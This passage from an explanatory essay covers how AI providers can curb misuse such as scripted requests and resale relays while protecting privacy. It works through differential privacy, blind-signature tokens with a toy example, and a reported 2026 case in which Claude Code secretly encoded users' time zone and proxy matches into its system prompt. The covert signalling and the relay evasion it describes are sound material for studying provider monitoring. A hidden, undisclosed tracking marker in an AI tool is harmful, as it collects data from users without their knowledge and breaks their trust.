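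Suppose one user runs a script that sends 600 programming requests. The count of people rises by one, which the noise hides. The provider could instead count up to 600 requests per person, but the noise would then have a standard deviation of about 850, more than the script's entire traffic. Counting at most ten requests per person would cut the standard deviation to about 14, but it would also cut the script's contribution to ten. Changing the limit doesn't help, because the privacy guarantee is designed to hide what any one person did.

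Repeated releases also weaken the guarantee. For someone who uses the assistant every day, thirty daily counts with ε = 1 can add up to ε = 30. The guarantee then allows that person's data to change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to e³⁰, about ten trillion, which makes it practically meaningless. Differential privacy therefore works much better for publishing how people use a model, or for noticing that a new public tool has affected thousands of applications, than for choosing an account to review.

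### Limits without names

Some limits don't require anyone to know who the user is. An *anonymous credential* lets people prove, without revealing who they are, that they have permission to do something. David Chaum developed the basic idea in the 1980s, and Privacy Pass, an internet standard from 2024, uses it to let people show websites that they have passed a check elsewhere.

One version relies on a *blind signature*, with which an issuer signs a number without seeing it. The issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. The user picks a token m and a random number r, and the exchange goes as follows, keeping only the remainder after division by N at each step:

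1. The user sends m × rᵉ, which hides m.
2. The issuer raises this to the power d and returns the result, which equals mᵈ × r.
3. The user divides by r and is left with mᵈ, a valid signature on m.

With the toy values N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, let the token be 5 and the random number 2. The user calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 7. The issuer signs it by calculating 7⁷ and returns the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 28. The user divides 28 by 2 to get the token's signature, 14. Anyone can check the signature, because 14³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The issuer has seen 7 and 28, but the token is later spent with the numbers 5 and 14. With much larger numbers and a few extra precautions, the issuer can't tell which user it signed that token for.

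A provider could give every person who passes an identity check 50 such tokens a day and require one with each request. It would keep a list of spent tokens so that nobody could use one twice. A script would then need another person's tokens to send more than 50 requests a day, and the provider wouldn't know whose recipe requests it was answering.

Anonymity would also prevent the provider from seeing that Houze's two suspicious conversations came from the same person. A relay could buy tokens from 1,000 people and send 50,000 requests a day. The text of the requests may undo this anonymity anyway, since a long conversation repeats its earlier turns and people often mention their names.

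Some designs give each user a lasting pseudonym within one application. The provider could then profile a user of a recipe assistant, and block her if necessary, without being able to recognise her in a flower shop's chatbot. That level of privacy seems about right for a recipe assistant, but someone who spread a harmful task over several applications would look like several people to the provider.

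### The hidden marker in Claude Code

A provider can also collect information through software on the user's computer. In mid-2026, users examining Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, discovered that it had been collecting such information without their knowledge. It checked for only two time zone settings, Asia/Shanghai and Asia/Urumqi, both in China, though some reports described this as a check for Asian time zones in general.

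According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, the check ran only if the user had set up a proxy, which sent requests to Anthropic through another server. The program then checked the computer's time zone and compared the proxy's address with a list. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户*, reports that the list had 147 entries, including Chinese technology companies, AI laboratories and many relays.

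Claude Code put the result in the system prompt it sent with each request. If the time zone was Chinese, a date such as 2026-06-30 became 2026/06/30. The apostrophe in "Today's date is" changed to one of three characters that look almost the same, depending on whether the proxy matched a Chinese domain, a Chinese AI laboratory or both. The two date formats and four apostrophes, including the ordinary one, gave eight combinations, or three bits of information.

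The method was well suited to relays. Okta notes that a relay can hide its customers' network addresses from the provider. But a relay normally forwards the system prompt, and an operator who didn't know about the apostrophe would have forwarded that too.

Three bits is very little data, and people objected mainly to the secrecy. The release notes didn't mention the check, and the code was disguised so that a simple search wouldn't find it. The Reddit user who posted the discovery called it "a fundamental violation of user trust". Claude Code can read files and run commands on a user's computer, so people have to trust it with much more than their time zone. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) described the code as "spyware-like".

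Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team confirmed that the check existed. He described it as an experiment launched in March to prevent account abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, though users traced it to a version released on April 2. He said that the team had since introduced stronger protections, had been meaning to remove the check for a while, and would remove it in the next day's release, which reports date to July 1 or 2. 屠 (2026) observed in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码* that Anthropic neither disputed the technical findings nor explained why it had kept the check secret. Malwarebytes reported that Anthropic had removed the code quickly but had not yet published a detailed account of what happened.

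The marker was useful for indicating misuse but would have been poor evidence on its own. A German engineer on a business trip to Shanghai could have triggered the time-zone check by connecting through her employer's legitimate gateway. A reseller's customer could have avoided it by changing the clock settings. Shihipar didn't say in the statement whether anyone lost an account because of the marker.

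European law would make a similar check risky. Besides the GDPR, EU rules generally require consent before software reads information from someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person has asked for. Detecting resellers is probably not strictly necessary for the coding help a programmer asks Claude Code to provide.

Anthropic had a reason for secrecy, since a relay could defeat the marker with one line of code that replaced the apostrophe. But it could have announced that Claude Code reports time zones and proxy settings to detect resale, while keeping the list of domains and the exact signal secret. Some relay operators would have started looking for the signal sooner, but they would still have had to find it, and the secret version lasted only about three months.
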